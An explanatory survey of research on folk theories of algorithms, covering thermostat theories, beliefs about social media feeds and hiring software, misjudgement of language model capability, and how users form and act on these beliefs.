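# Folk theories of algorithms and public misjudgement of AI capability

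## What is a folk theory, and what does it mean to misjudge an AI system?

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works that people form and act on. Folk theories of algorithms concern software whose workings its users cannot see, such as the program that orders posts in a social media feed or the one that sorts job applications. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, began collecting these explanations in the 2010s, mostly from social media users. The subject has since widened to include chatbots and other AI systems. Most people cannot inspect these systems but still have to decide what to trust them with, and voters and officials have to decide what to do about them. Their ideas of how the systems work affect what they expect the systems to be able to do, and those expectations can be too high or too low.

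### Theories, models, beliefs and attitudes

Megan French and Jeffrey Hancock, communication researchers at Stanford, gave the field a working definition in 2017. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) quotes the definition, which describes a folk theory as an "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what a person thinks about the system and does with it. Someone who believes "my posts reach few people because I don't pay for a subscription" has a folk theory in this sense. The belief includes a cause, and it implies a prediction (paying would help) and an action (subscribing).

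The idea of a folk theory is older than social media. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare described folk theories in 2011 as causal theories that people build "to explain, interpret, and intervene in the world around them". *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as one of four definitions used by researchers of algorithms. All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ on how causal it has to be. The loosest includes any "non-authoritative conceptions of the world" that circulate among non-professionals, so a vague sense that the algorithm spoils everything would qualify. The causal definition is more useful for questions about capability because causal theories yield expectations that people can check. However, a researcher who looks for causal theories may attribute one to a person who had little more than a hunch.

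A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe it as an internal representation of how a system behaves that is good enough to answer what-if questions for some task. Someone can have a good mental model of a refrigerator's controls without knowing any thermodynamics. A folk theory can include much more, such as beliefs about what the company behind the system wants. The two concepts also suit different research. Researchers can score a mental model by asking people to predict what the system will do, but only if they know the right answer. Alvarado and colleagues dropped the concept for their study of YouTube partly because outsiders know too little about YouTube's system to judge whether anyone's model is right.

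A lay belief is a single common-sense assumption, such as "AI rewards analytical people", and a folk theory may combine several. An attitude is a liking, a fear or a degree of trust, and does not by itself explain how anything works. Two people may distrust a hiring program equally, one because she thinks it counts keywords and the other because he thinks it copies the prejudices of past managers. They will rewrite their résumés differently, but a survey that measures only trust will not show that their reasons differ.

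The psychologist Zhicheng Lin points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) finds folk theories of AI among researchers and policymakers too, often alongside technical knowledge.

### The thermostat

The best worked-out example of a folk theory concerns home heating rather than software. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy, then 12 people more closely about their heating, and compared their accounts with hourly recordings of thermostat settings in New Jersey townhouses. Kempton called the theories "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from everyday life. He called them "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to similar cases, allow predictions and guide behaviour.

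Kempton found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a gas pedal and, when asked for similar devices, named faucets and electric mixers. Engineers accept the feedback theory. From his interviews and two small surveys, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the figure was rough because he lacked national data.

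The valve theory is false, but people who hold it still manage to heat their houses. A valve theorist who comes home to a cold house turns the dial well past the temperature they want, then turns it back once they feel warm. The air doesn't reach the wanted temperature any sooner, but it keeps getting warmer, which is more comfortable for a while because the walls, the furniture and the person's clothes are still cold. In freezing weather a valve theorist turns the dial up, while a feedback theorist sees no need to. The valve theorist's habit works better in many houses, because the outlying rooms do cool. Valve theorists also correctly expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, although the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell.

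The valve theory wastes fuel when someone turns the dial to 85°F to warm up fast, forgets to turn it back down, and pays to heat the whole house to 85°F. The theory also seems to encourage frequent adjustments. In one of the recorded houses, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever anyone was awake. Kempton attributed this to a valve theory, but he had not interviewed that household, and he conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature would produce the same pattern.

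People who hold the feedback theory can also make an expensive error. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in turning the heat down at night, because he thought reheating the house would use more fuel than keeping it warm. He understood that the thermostat works as a switch, but not that a cooler house loses less heat all night. Kempton thought this mistake was much costlier than the valve theorist's, and worried that if everyone adopted the feedback theory, they might lose their reason for turning the heat down at night. A person can therefore understand the mechanism better and still predict the fuel bill less accurately.

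Folk theories also survive contrary evidence. Bill had noticed his parents' furnace switching itself on and off at night and decided that some thermostats were more sophisticated than others. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial. He also called himself "ignorant" about thermostats in the same interview in which he laid out a complete theory of them. Asking people whether they understand a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have a theory of it. Watching what they do has limits as well. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year, and 24.5% of the households hardly touched the controls, which is consistent with almost any theory of how they work.

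### Feeds, screening systems and language models

A ranking feed is a stream of posts or videos that software orders by predicting what the user will respond to. X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the main timeline. The software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores them, filters out those that are stale or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the score as a weighted sum, S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user reacts in way k and wₖ is the weight X gives that reaction. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5 (by August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5.0). Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 1% chance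 of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.135 + 0.05 = 0.185. A post with a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.027 + 0.2 = 0.227, and ranks higher. Users see the order but not these numbers. The published code does not fully explain the ranking either. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the code depends on a model, a list or a setting that X left out.

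A screening system scores, sorts or rejects people, most often job applicants. In the sequence that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes, the software extracts the facts from a résumé and a job description, converts both into a form it can compare, scores the match and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), early systems searched for exact keywords, but newer ones can compare by meaning, so they can recognise the same experience described in other words. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) places fixed conditions, such as a work permit or a location, before any ranking. Rejected applicants usually cannot tell whether a fixed condition, a low score or a person was responsible. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the same score means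 different things when different language models produce it, and that all four models it tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when that résumé came second.

A large language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In Lin's account, training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer then adjusts these weights using example answers and human ratings. After that they stay fixed, so the model itself does not learn from a conversation, although the product around it may store notes or logs. To produce an answer, the software picks one token after another from the probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The company also adds standing instructions, search and tools to the product. The product can carry out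 the model's output as a command and feed the result back in for the next step. Two products built on the same base model may therefore differ greatly in what they get done. Lin accepts "just autocomplete" as a fair description of the training but objects to applying it to the whole system, which is much the same mistake as the husband's with the thermostat.

### Calibration, and errors that cancel

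Calibration is the match between how likely people think success is and how often it happens. If people give an AI system a 70% chance of completing each of a hundred tasks and it completes about 70, they are well calibrated on those tasks. Overestimating the system means expecting it to do better on a task than it does, and underestimating it means expecting it to do worse.

Suppose people give a system a 70% chance on tasks where it succeeds 40% of the time, and a 20% chance on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time. Their estimates are 30 points too high for the first kind and 40 points too low for the second, so they will hand over tasks the system usually fails and hold back tasks it would usually do well. With equal numbers of each, the average signed error is (30 − 40) / 2 = −5 points, which makes them look only slightly pessimistic and nearly accurate. The average absolute error,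 which ignores direction, is (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 points.

The signed average also depends on which tasks the researcher happened to ask about. Here are the same people, with the same beliefs, facing three different mixes:

| Share of tasks they overrate | Average expectation | Average success | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 56% | −26 | 38 |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | −5 | 35 |
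| 80% | 60% | 44% | +16 | 32 |

Whether the public overestimates AI depends on which tasks a survey asks about. One survey could find that the public underestimates AI and another that it overestimates AI, even if both calculated their results correctly, and the absolute error would be almost the same.

Judging a system well also takes more than calibration. Someone who answered "50%" to every question in the evenly mixed survey would be perfectly calibrated overall, because the system succeeds half the time, but would have no idea which tasks to give it.

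### Four things to be wrong about

A survey question about "AI" can concern the best existing model, the product on the respondent's phone, how reliably that product works, or what AI will be able to do in the future. A person can overestimate one of these and underestimate another. For example, someone who has only used a weak free chatbot may underestimate the best models and still trust the chatbot's answers too much.

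The usual measures for the best existing model are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of five hours, and either figure may appear in a headline. Benchmark scores are too high if the answers were in the model's training data, and too low if the testers gave it poor tools. Once the top models solve nearly everything, the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. A five-hour horizon in programming, where a computer can often check the result, is weak evidence about five hours of legal work or nursing. Both measures are of capability,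 meaning what a system can do under good conditions.

An AI product needs to be tested on the tasks its users bring to it, because a published score for a model of the same name may come from a version with more computing time or better tools. Lin advises specifying the surrounding product, its tools and its sampling settings whenever one describes what a model can do. Users can also judge a product from their own experience, but that evidence is biased because people seldom try tasks they assume will fail.

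Measuring reliability requires repeated trials. An 80% horizon is a better guide to reliability than a 50% horizon, but 80% is still low for many purposes. If a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each of five one-hour steps, it will complete all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A 50% rate may mean that a model completes every task on half its attempts, or that it always completes the same half of the tasks. Users can adapt to the second pattern once they know which tasks the model completes. Failure counts are also unreliable when users can't recognise a wrong answer, and those are often the cases in which they most wanted help.

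Forecasts of AI progress can only be checked against later events. If someone gave a breakthrough a 20% chance and it happened, that alone doesn't show they were badly calibrated, since one in five such events should happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. The forecasts that have already come due also tend to be short-range ones with clear answers, so a good record on next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence for the accuracy of a guess about 2040. Warnings are also hard to judge, because a government that believes one may act on it and prevent the predicted harm.

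## What do people believe about the feeds that rank what they see?

### Not knowing there is a filter

Many Facebook users in the mid-2010s had no theory of how the News Feed chose posts, because they thought it showed them everything. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and social class. They asked each person whether a public story posted by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. From the answers to this and other questions about settings and missed posts, they judged that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know Facebook filtered the feed. These people thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough.

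The researchers then showed all the participants what the filter had left out. Their program, FeedVis, listed up to a week of posts by a person's friends in one column and the posts that had reached the person's feed in another. A second screen grouped friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (at most 10%) to "mostly shown" (at least 90%). Some participants discovered that friends they thought were silent or had left Facebook had been posting all along. Others had taken the silence personally, including one who had never seen a certain friend post anything and had concluded that they weren't close. That participant later quit Facebook, telling the researchers, "I felt like I was being lied to".

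That reaction was unusual. Participants could re-sort the results as they liked, and they moved 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the posts. Eslami and colleagues took the first figure as a sign that the algorithm classified friendships badly. The lower figure for posts fits better with the response of the 21 people who came to appreciate the filter during the session, once they saw that much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends. The researchers wrote to everyone two to six months later, and 30 replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 said they had started to manipulate it. The ten who did not reply may have been less satisfied.

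The participants who already knew about the filter were much more active on Facebook. They visited 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, although a few extremely frequent visitors probably account for much of the gap. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and Facebook showed such managers how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, so Eslami and colleagues concluded that exposure to a filtered feed is not enough to reveal the filter. With 40 participants, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Knowing about the filter could also lead to some kinds of activity, since people who know about it have more reason to experiment with its settings.

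Rader and Gray surveyed Facebook users about whether the News Feed showed them every post their friends created. They sorted the written answers into six kinds of belief, which Alvarado and colleagues summarise. Some respondents read whatever appeared and assumed nothing was filtered. Some thought friends had excluded them from a post's audience, which is sometimes true, since Facebook lets people restrict who sees a post. Others thought they had to intervene to see what they preferred, some blamed the feed for posts they had missed, and some noticed patterns that did not fit their expectations. The last group speculated openly about an algorithm.

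People can know that a feed is filtered without understanding how. In a US survey that the Benton Institute describes in *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, 53% of adult Facebook users said they did not understand why the feed included some posts and left out others. Only 38% of users aged 50 and over said they had a good understanding. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 well-educated YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, and found that they generally knew software recommended videos to them but had a limited understanding of how it did so.

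### Ten theories of one feed

While looking at FeedVis, the Illinois participants also tried to explain what they saw. Eslami and colleagues reported these explanations in a later paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). Both papers describe 40 users and the same program, so two of the best-known studies in the field seem to rest on the same group of people in one part of Illinois. The researchers interviewed participants before, during and after they saw the alternative feeds, and identified ten folk theories. Quartz lists all ten in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, with examples in the participants' words.

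| Theory | Supposed reason that a post appears |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The user interacts a lot with the friend who posted it |
| Global popularity | Many people have liked it or commented on it |
| Format | It is plain text rather than a photo or video, or the reverse |
| Original content | The friend made it instead of resharing it |
| Narcissus | The friend is similar to the user, for instance a fellow rugby player |
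| Loud and quiet friends | The friend posts more often, or less often, than others |
| Fresh blood | The friendship is new |
| Control panel | The user's settings and past hiding of posts allow it |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything about the user and has its reasons |
| Randomness | Chance |

The paper's main design result concerned "seams", visible hints of how an automated system operates. Software companies usually hide these to make a product feel effortless. The two columns in FeedVis restored a seam by showing users which posts had gone in and which had come out. With this view, people could quickly develop theories, and they made plans based on them. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), argues that such designs make people's use of a feed better informed and more engaging.

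A theory developed quickly may still be wrong, however. FeedVis showed users the results of the ranking but none of its rules. If a friend posted twenty times in a week and two of the posts got through, four of the ten theories would fit: the user seldom interacts with the friend, the friend posts too much, the friend mostly reshares other people's material, or Facebook picks one post in ten at random. Later work on seams has a similar gap, because people can trust a ranking more without understanding it any better. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues tried a feed-building tool with 21 users of Mastodon, a social network that no single company runs, and found that visible seams can increase people's trust in the ranking.

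### What the feed measures

Most of the ten theories are about what the software uses to rank posts. Participants found the personal engagement theory the most useful. The paper takes its title from one participant who acted on this theory by usually hiding a post from the feed after liking it, because liking something did not mean wanting to hear about it constantly.

The engagement and popularity theories both resemble X's published scoring formula, which gives weight to likes and replies. They are therefore roughly right about X, but may not be right about Facebook, which was using close to 100,000 factors at the time, according to Eslami and colleagues. With so many factors, even a narrow theory could be true of some posts for some users. One participant was convinced that plain text reached more people than a post with a photo or video. Another thought that a picture needed a comment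 to appear in friends' feeds. Neither could test their theory fairly, because no two posts differ only in format.

Newer folk theories about feeds are often complaints about what the feeds fail to measure. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held seven workshops between March and July 2024 with 21 people who reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper describes them as diagnosed with mental illness, but the researchers accepted self-diagnosis and did not check. The participants were mostly in their twenties and used Instagram, YouTube and TikTok most. They believed that the software counted clicks, comments and viewing time regardless of the reason for them. A person who comments on a video to correct a falsehood about mental illness therefore expects to be shown more videos like it, and has to decide whether the correction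 is worth that.

On X, at least, this theory looks partly right, because the formula has a weight for replies and angry replies count too. Milton and colleagues' participants also thought that feeds ignored how emotionally heavy posts were, so a grim video about mental health might appear as soon as they opened an app and spoil their day. They did not want all such videos removed, and some valued other people's accounts of experiences like their own when they were in the mood.

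The same people worried about what their feed could reveal about them. They assumed that recommendations reflected what they had looked at before, and that anyone who glanced at their screen would assume so too. One participant had searched for symptoms elsewhere and then saw content in the feed that seemed to come from that search. Milton and colleagues call this the theory of algorithmic leakage.

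The subject of the theories has changed along with the feeds. Facebook's feed in 2015 drew on posts from friends and pages the user followed, so people could notice that someone was missing and look for a reason. Some blamed the friend. The platforms in the 2024 workshops could recommend a post from almost anywhere. People wouldn't notice the absence of a stranger's video they never knew existed, and participants mostly theorized about why something unwanted appeared.

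### Whose interests the feed serves

In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) studied what people think the company wants from a feed, as well as what they think its software counts. They collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people. With a second group of 1,547, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, and they repeated the analysis with another 1,597. They found four folk theories, in which the feed is a rational assistant, an unwanted observer, a transparent platform or a corporate black box. The first two differ over whose interests the system serves, and the last two over whether anyone can see how it works. The same four theories appeared for both Facebook and Twitter, which suggests that people start from a general idea of what technology companies are like and apply it to each feed.

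In *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020), Ytre-Arne and Moe analysed written answers to a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians and found five theories: algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. Other researchers had described "digital resignation", in which people dislike data collection but see no point in resisting. Ytre-Arne and Moe thought "irritation" was a better word, and saw in it a small potential for political action. Some of the five theories are closer to attitudes than to causal explanations, since calling algorithms practical, for example, explains little about how they work.

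Alvarado and colleagues describe two other studies in which people gave the software a character. In research by Siles and colleagues on Spotify, some users thought of the system as a social being that watched them in order to make recommendations, and others as a machine that they trained. In interviews by Wu and colleagues, people who make YouTube videos pictured the algorithm as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they have to bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps viewers hooked. Alvarado and colleagues' own interviewees, who watched videos but didn't make them, attributed their recommendations to themselves, other users, the algorithm and the company. Whether people include the company matters for public policy, because those who leave it out have no particular reason to ask anything of it.

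Milton and colleagues' participants believed that the company knew its feed was addictive and kept it that way for money. This belief affected how they read messages telling them to stop scrolling or take a break. They found such messages patronising and were angry when the platform sent them, but found similar messages from video creators helpful. Platforms clearly earn more when people stay longer. Some participants also thought the companies meant to affect their well-being, which is a stronger claim and one that users cannot confirm from their feeds. Software that maximises viewing time will show upsetting videos if people keep watching them, and to the viewer this looks the same as a deliberate attempt to upset.

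People also differ in how much they think the system knows. Participants who held the Eye of Providence theory saw Facebook as powerful, perceptive and beyond understanding. One of them saw "very liberal posts" from friends and took this as a sign that Facebook had worked out his politics, though he might just have had liberal friends. Pranav Malhotra's 2026 article on urban upper-middle-class Indians takes its title from a similar thought, "They have my kundli" (a birth chart in Hindu astrology). According to the University of Michigan's notice *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians’ beliefs about algorithms*, Malhotra's in-depth interviews highlight how social status and cultural narratives about technology shape people's understanding of feeds. Most of the other research comes from the United States and Europe, so its lists of theories may leave out ideas common elsewhere.

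### Whom the feed favours

Some users care most about whether the feed treats people like them fairly. Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021). The participants believed that TikTok's algorithm actively suppressed posts connected with marginalised groups, and they named race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and political causes. Karizat and colleagues called this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, in which the algorithm works like a strainer that holds back certain identities and lets others through. They describe users whose identities get through as having algorithmic privilege.

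The beliefs of fifteen people cannot establish that suppression happens. A researcher would have to compare the reach of similar posts by different kinds of people, or see the ranking code and its data. There is some outside reason to take the belief seriously: Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, who interviewed 24 marginalised users about moderation for *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, state that such users have a disproportionate share of their posts removed. But removing a post and ranking it low are separate operations, and a platform could be unfair in only one of them.

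The word "actively" is the hardest part of the theory to test. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions can show a group's posts to fewer people without any rule against that group. This would happen if viewers scrolled past the group's posts more often, because the software would then predict fewer reactions to them. The people affected would see the same drop in views as if an employee had ordered it. They would be right that the feed put them at a disadvantage but might be wrong about why. The remedy depends on the cause, because the company could delete a rule but would have to redesign how the software predicts reactions.

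Later studies describe a different complaint, that the feed shows a group but stereotypes it. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. These users worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity but kept encountering violence, stereotypes and assumptions about the language they spoke. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a study of Black femme video makers, similarly extends the Identity Strainer Theory to describe a platform that fits them into a few familiar narratives. View counts would not reveal this problem, because a stereotyped post may still get many views.

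### Whether users can steer it

Only two of the ten Facebook theories gave users much to act on. When the researchers set participants tasks such as making a cousin's story appear in the feed, people relied on the personal engagement theory (interact more with the cousin) or the control panel theory (change a setting). Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to do it. One of them said she would happily do what Facebook required if it told her what that was. The other eight theories, such as the idea that Facebook favours new friends or picks stories at random, might explain a feed but don't give users much help in changing it.

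Participants in the 2015 follow-up generally felt more in control after the study. They had switched the feed to show the most recent posts, liked posts more selectively, or visited friends' pages so that those friends would "pop up" again. Eslami and colleagues recorded this feeling but did not measure whether the feeds had changed as intended. Users can see the effect of switching to the most recent posts. Liking fewer things may also have an effect, but users can't compare the result with the feed their old habits would have produced.

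A decade later, Milton and colleagues heard mostly about controls that seemed to do nothing. Almost every participant said this of the buttons for showing disinterest. One person reported blocking an account "like seven times" and still seeing its posts. Participants could not tell "not interested" from "do not recommend", so they tried both. When neither helped, some blocked a video's maker to avoid a single topic, and lost the maker's other videos, which they had liked. Several wanted a way to reset a feed that had gone wrong. One participant's feed had moved from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos.

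The two studies do not show that feeds became less controllable, because their participants differed. The first group had attended a session some months earlier in which a tool showed them what the filter left out of their own feeds. The second group had mental health problems, and the researchers had asked them how feeds affected their well-being. A disinterest button might also work only partly. If it cut unwanted videos from ten a day to six, a user could reasonably decide that it was broken.

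### Small samples and a hidden algorithm

Most of this research relies on interviews with 15 to 40 people, few of them chosen at random. Even if Eslami and colleagues' 40 participants had been a random sample of Facebook users, the 95% confidence interval for the share who did not know about the filter would run from about 47% to 77%. Interviews are better for discovering theories than for measuring how common they are, and small samples can miss some. If one user in twenty holds a theory, there is a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that a random sample of 15 users includes no one who holds it, and a 13% chance with a sample of 40.

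Larger surveys can measure how common a theory is, but the lists of theories that researchers have drawn up from surveys and interviews don't match. Rader and Gray list six beliefs, Eslami and colleagues ten theories, Ytre-Arne and Moe five, and French and Hancock four. The researchers asked different questions and sorted the answers in their own ways, so nobody can combine the results or tell whether a theory has become more common since 2015. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed the wider literature on how people understand algorithms and found that it was growing fast but lacked a cohesive framework.

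Nearly all of the evidence is also self-report. People who have just seen the two columns of FeedVis, with a researcher waiting for an explanation, may invent a theory on the spot and never think of it again. The changes in behaviour that participants reported by email months later are equally hard to verify. In Milton and colleagues' workshops, the researchers paraphrased participants in their notes and made no recordings. This was considerate given the subject, but it added another layer of interpretation between what participants said and the published theories.

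The most serious weakness is that researchers usually can't see the algorithm either. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*, an early paper from the group behind FeedVis, identified this as a particular difficulty of studying feeds. Researchers can record that someone believes photos reach fewer people than text, but without access to the algorithm they can't tell whether the belief is right. Company statements help a little. YouTube has said that it considers viewing time, likes and dislikes, and what similar viewers watched, so a viewer who mentions those factors has good support for that belief, but the company has not said how much each one counts.

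The researchers argue that beliefs about feeds affect behaviour whether or not they are correct. Eslami and colleagues give two examples from earlier work. Some teenagers thought Facebook favoured posts with commercial keywords, so they added product names to their own. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because they were popular with other users. Rader and Gray add that a feed takes users' behaviour as input, so even a false belief can change what it shows next.

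This is a good reason to study folk theories, and it is enough for a designer who wants to know why people press the wrong button. But it doesn't help us assess how well people judge a system, because that requires independent knowledge of what the system does. Eslami and colleagues could call the belief about new mothers false because earlier research had examined why the pictures were so common. Nobody has done equivalent research on most of the theories people hold about their feeds.

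## Where do these beliefs come from, and what do people do because of them?

### Watching the feed and asking around

People build their theories of a feed mainly by using it. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a university in the American Midwest. Each person talked about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewers wrote on cards every factor that a participant thought affected who saw their posts, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. Most people made a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The interviewers then offered cards with factors from earlier research, such as location and celebrity status, which participants could add or leave out.

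About 89% of the participants used evidence from the platform. One was an exchange student whose friends were mostly in Singapore. Posts by new friends in the United States didn't rise above the posts from Singapore, so the student decided Instagram ignored location. The inference was reasonable, but the student may have interacted more with the older friends, which could have hidden a small effect of location. Another participant noticed Facebook's button for hiding similar content and concluded that the content of a post must affect its ranking. This assumes the button works, which the people in Milton and colleagues' workshops doubted.

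Half of the participants combined what they saw on the platform with evidence from elsewhere, mostly from friends and the press. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, because strangers' posts turned up after a friend had commented on them. This participant became convinced when a boyfriend said the same thing, based on a Reddit post whose writer may also have been guessing from experience. People can mistake another user's theory for expert confirmation in this way.

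Which evidence participants relied on seemed to depend on their web skills. Everyone who relied only on the platform scored above the group's average on a test of these skills, and everyone who relied only on outside sources scored below it. But if 25 of the 28 used evidence from the platform, only about three can have relied on outside sources alone, so the link with weaker skills is tentative. The participants who checked one source against another before acting all wanted to present a polished image online, and perhaps took more care because they had more to lose. People also filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions about the company. One Instagram user reasoned that celebrities' posts must go to the top because they make money for Instagram.

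DeVito and colleagues classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not judge the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in the second round of cards. Another stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. The people with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations, and one of them refused every new card. The exercise may overstate how easily beliefs change, because moving cards takes little effort and people may assume that a researcher who hands them a card thinks it matters. Kempton's interviewee Bill also sounded open to correction about his thermostat, but months later he was probably using it as before.

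### When the platform changes

An expectation violation is an outcome that contradicts a person's theory and prompts them to defend or revise it. Even a rumour of such an outcome can have this effect. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order its timeline by relevance to each user instead of showing the newest posts first. People protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest, coded 10,050 of them by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

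Many of the protesters said they used Twitter to follow sport and breaking news as it happened, and that a timeline out of order would be no good for this. About 13% of the reactions said the change would spoil a particular use or quality of Twitter, and another 12% accused Twitter of copying other platforms. The largest group, 31%, expressed anger without giving a reason. DeVito and colleagues interpret nearly all of these reactions as a response to a threatened status quo. This interpretation is convincing for the complaints about live sport, but less so for tweets that only insulted the company.

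Few of the tweets explained how the new timeline would work. Only 23% contained a folk theory of any sort, even under the researchers' broad definition, which included "Algorithms ruin everything". Roughly 70% of those theories were similarly abstract, treating the algorithm as an outside force that would do something to the timeline. The others, found in 717 of the 10,050 tweets (about 7%), gave at least a rough idea of how the software would choose by naming a criterion, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own priorities.

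More detailed theories tended to come with more detailed complaints. People's theories may determine what they object to, but DeVito and colleagues point out that people's objections could also determine their theories. Someone who loved live updates might hear about the change and settle on a theory in which live updates disappear. The tweets don't show which explanation is right. Since the change had not happened, they show people defending an expectation rather than revising one. Twitter introduced only some small features for promoting relevant tweets at the time, so the protesters were wrong about 2016, though X's main timeline now ranks posts.

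Users seldom get as clear a warning of a change as the BuzzFeed story. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted woman who fills her posts about queer life with keywords so that Facebook won't show them to her family. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something. She might find out only when a relative mentions one of the posts. To learn how people cope with such changes, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks with a series of prompts and then interviewed them. The participants were non-professional users who had more reason than most to care who saw their posts.

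DeVito found that adaptation depended on how complex a person's theorizing was and on their overall relationship with the platform, which DeVito describes in terms of "perceived platform spirit". Complexity would matter because a user who believes only that "the algorithm" buries posts has nothing to adjust when their audience shrinks, while one with a theory about keywords can try different ones. The relationship could matter because someone who trusts a platform may attribute a change to a fault, while someone who distrusts it may see hostility.

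DeVito counted anything users perceived as a change, whether or not the platform had altered anything. This makes sense in a study of how people adapt, because they can only respond to what they notice. However, some of the adaptation may have been a response to changes that never happened, and a person could give up a correct theory because of such a change.

### Training the feed and getting around it

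Many users give the software signals on purpose. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu, where people share pictures and videos, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Of these, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them as a hint to the software, and 19 had searched for a topic so that the feed would pick it up. Only two had liked posts as a deliberate signal, and one had talked out loud, believing the platform was listening.

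Some users considered how their actions would affect what other people saw. One woman swiped past posts instead of clicking "Not interested" because she thought that enough clicks would keep a post from people who needed it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had engaged with posts, or held back from doing so, to influence what others saw. Users sometimes coordinate their engagement to help creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

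Fedorova and colleagues also worked out when such a campaign could succeed. The recommender in their model has only some of the users' ratings and estimates the rest by reducing the table of ratings to its strongest patterns. If a small group has very different tastes from the majority, this can erase the group's pattern, so its members get popular items they don't want. Members of the majority can help by overrating a niche item. They have to raise its rating enough for the small group's pattern to survive, but not so much that the software treats them as members of that group.

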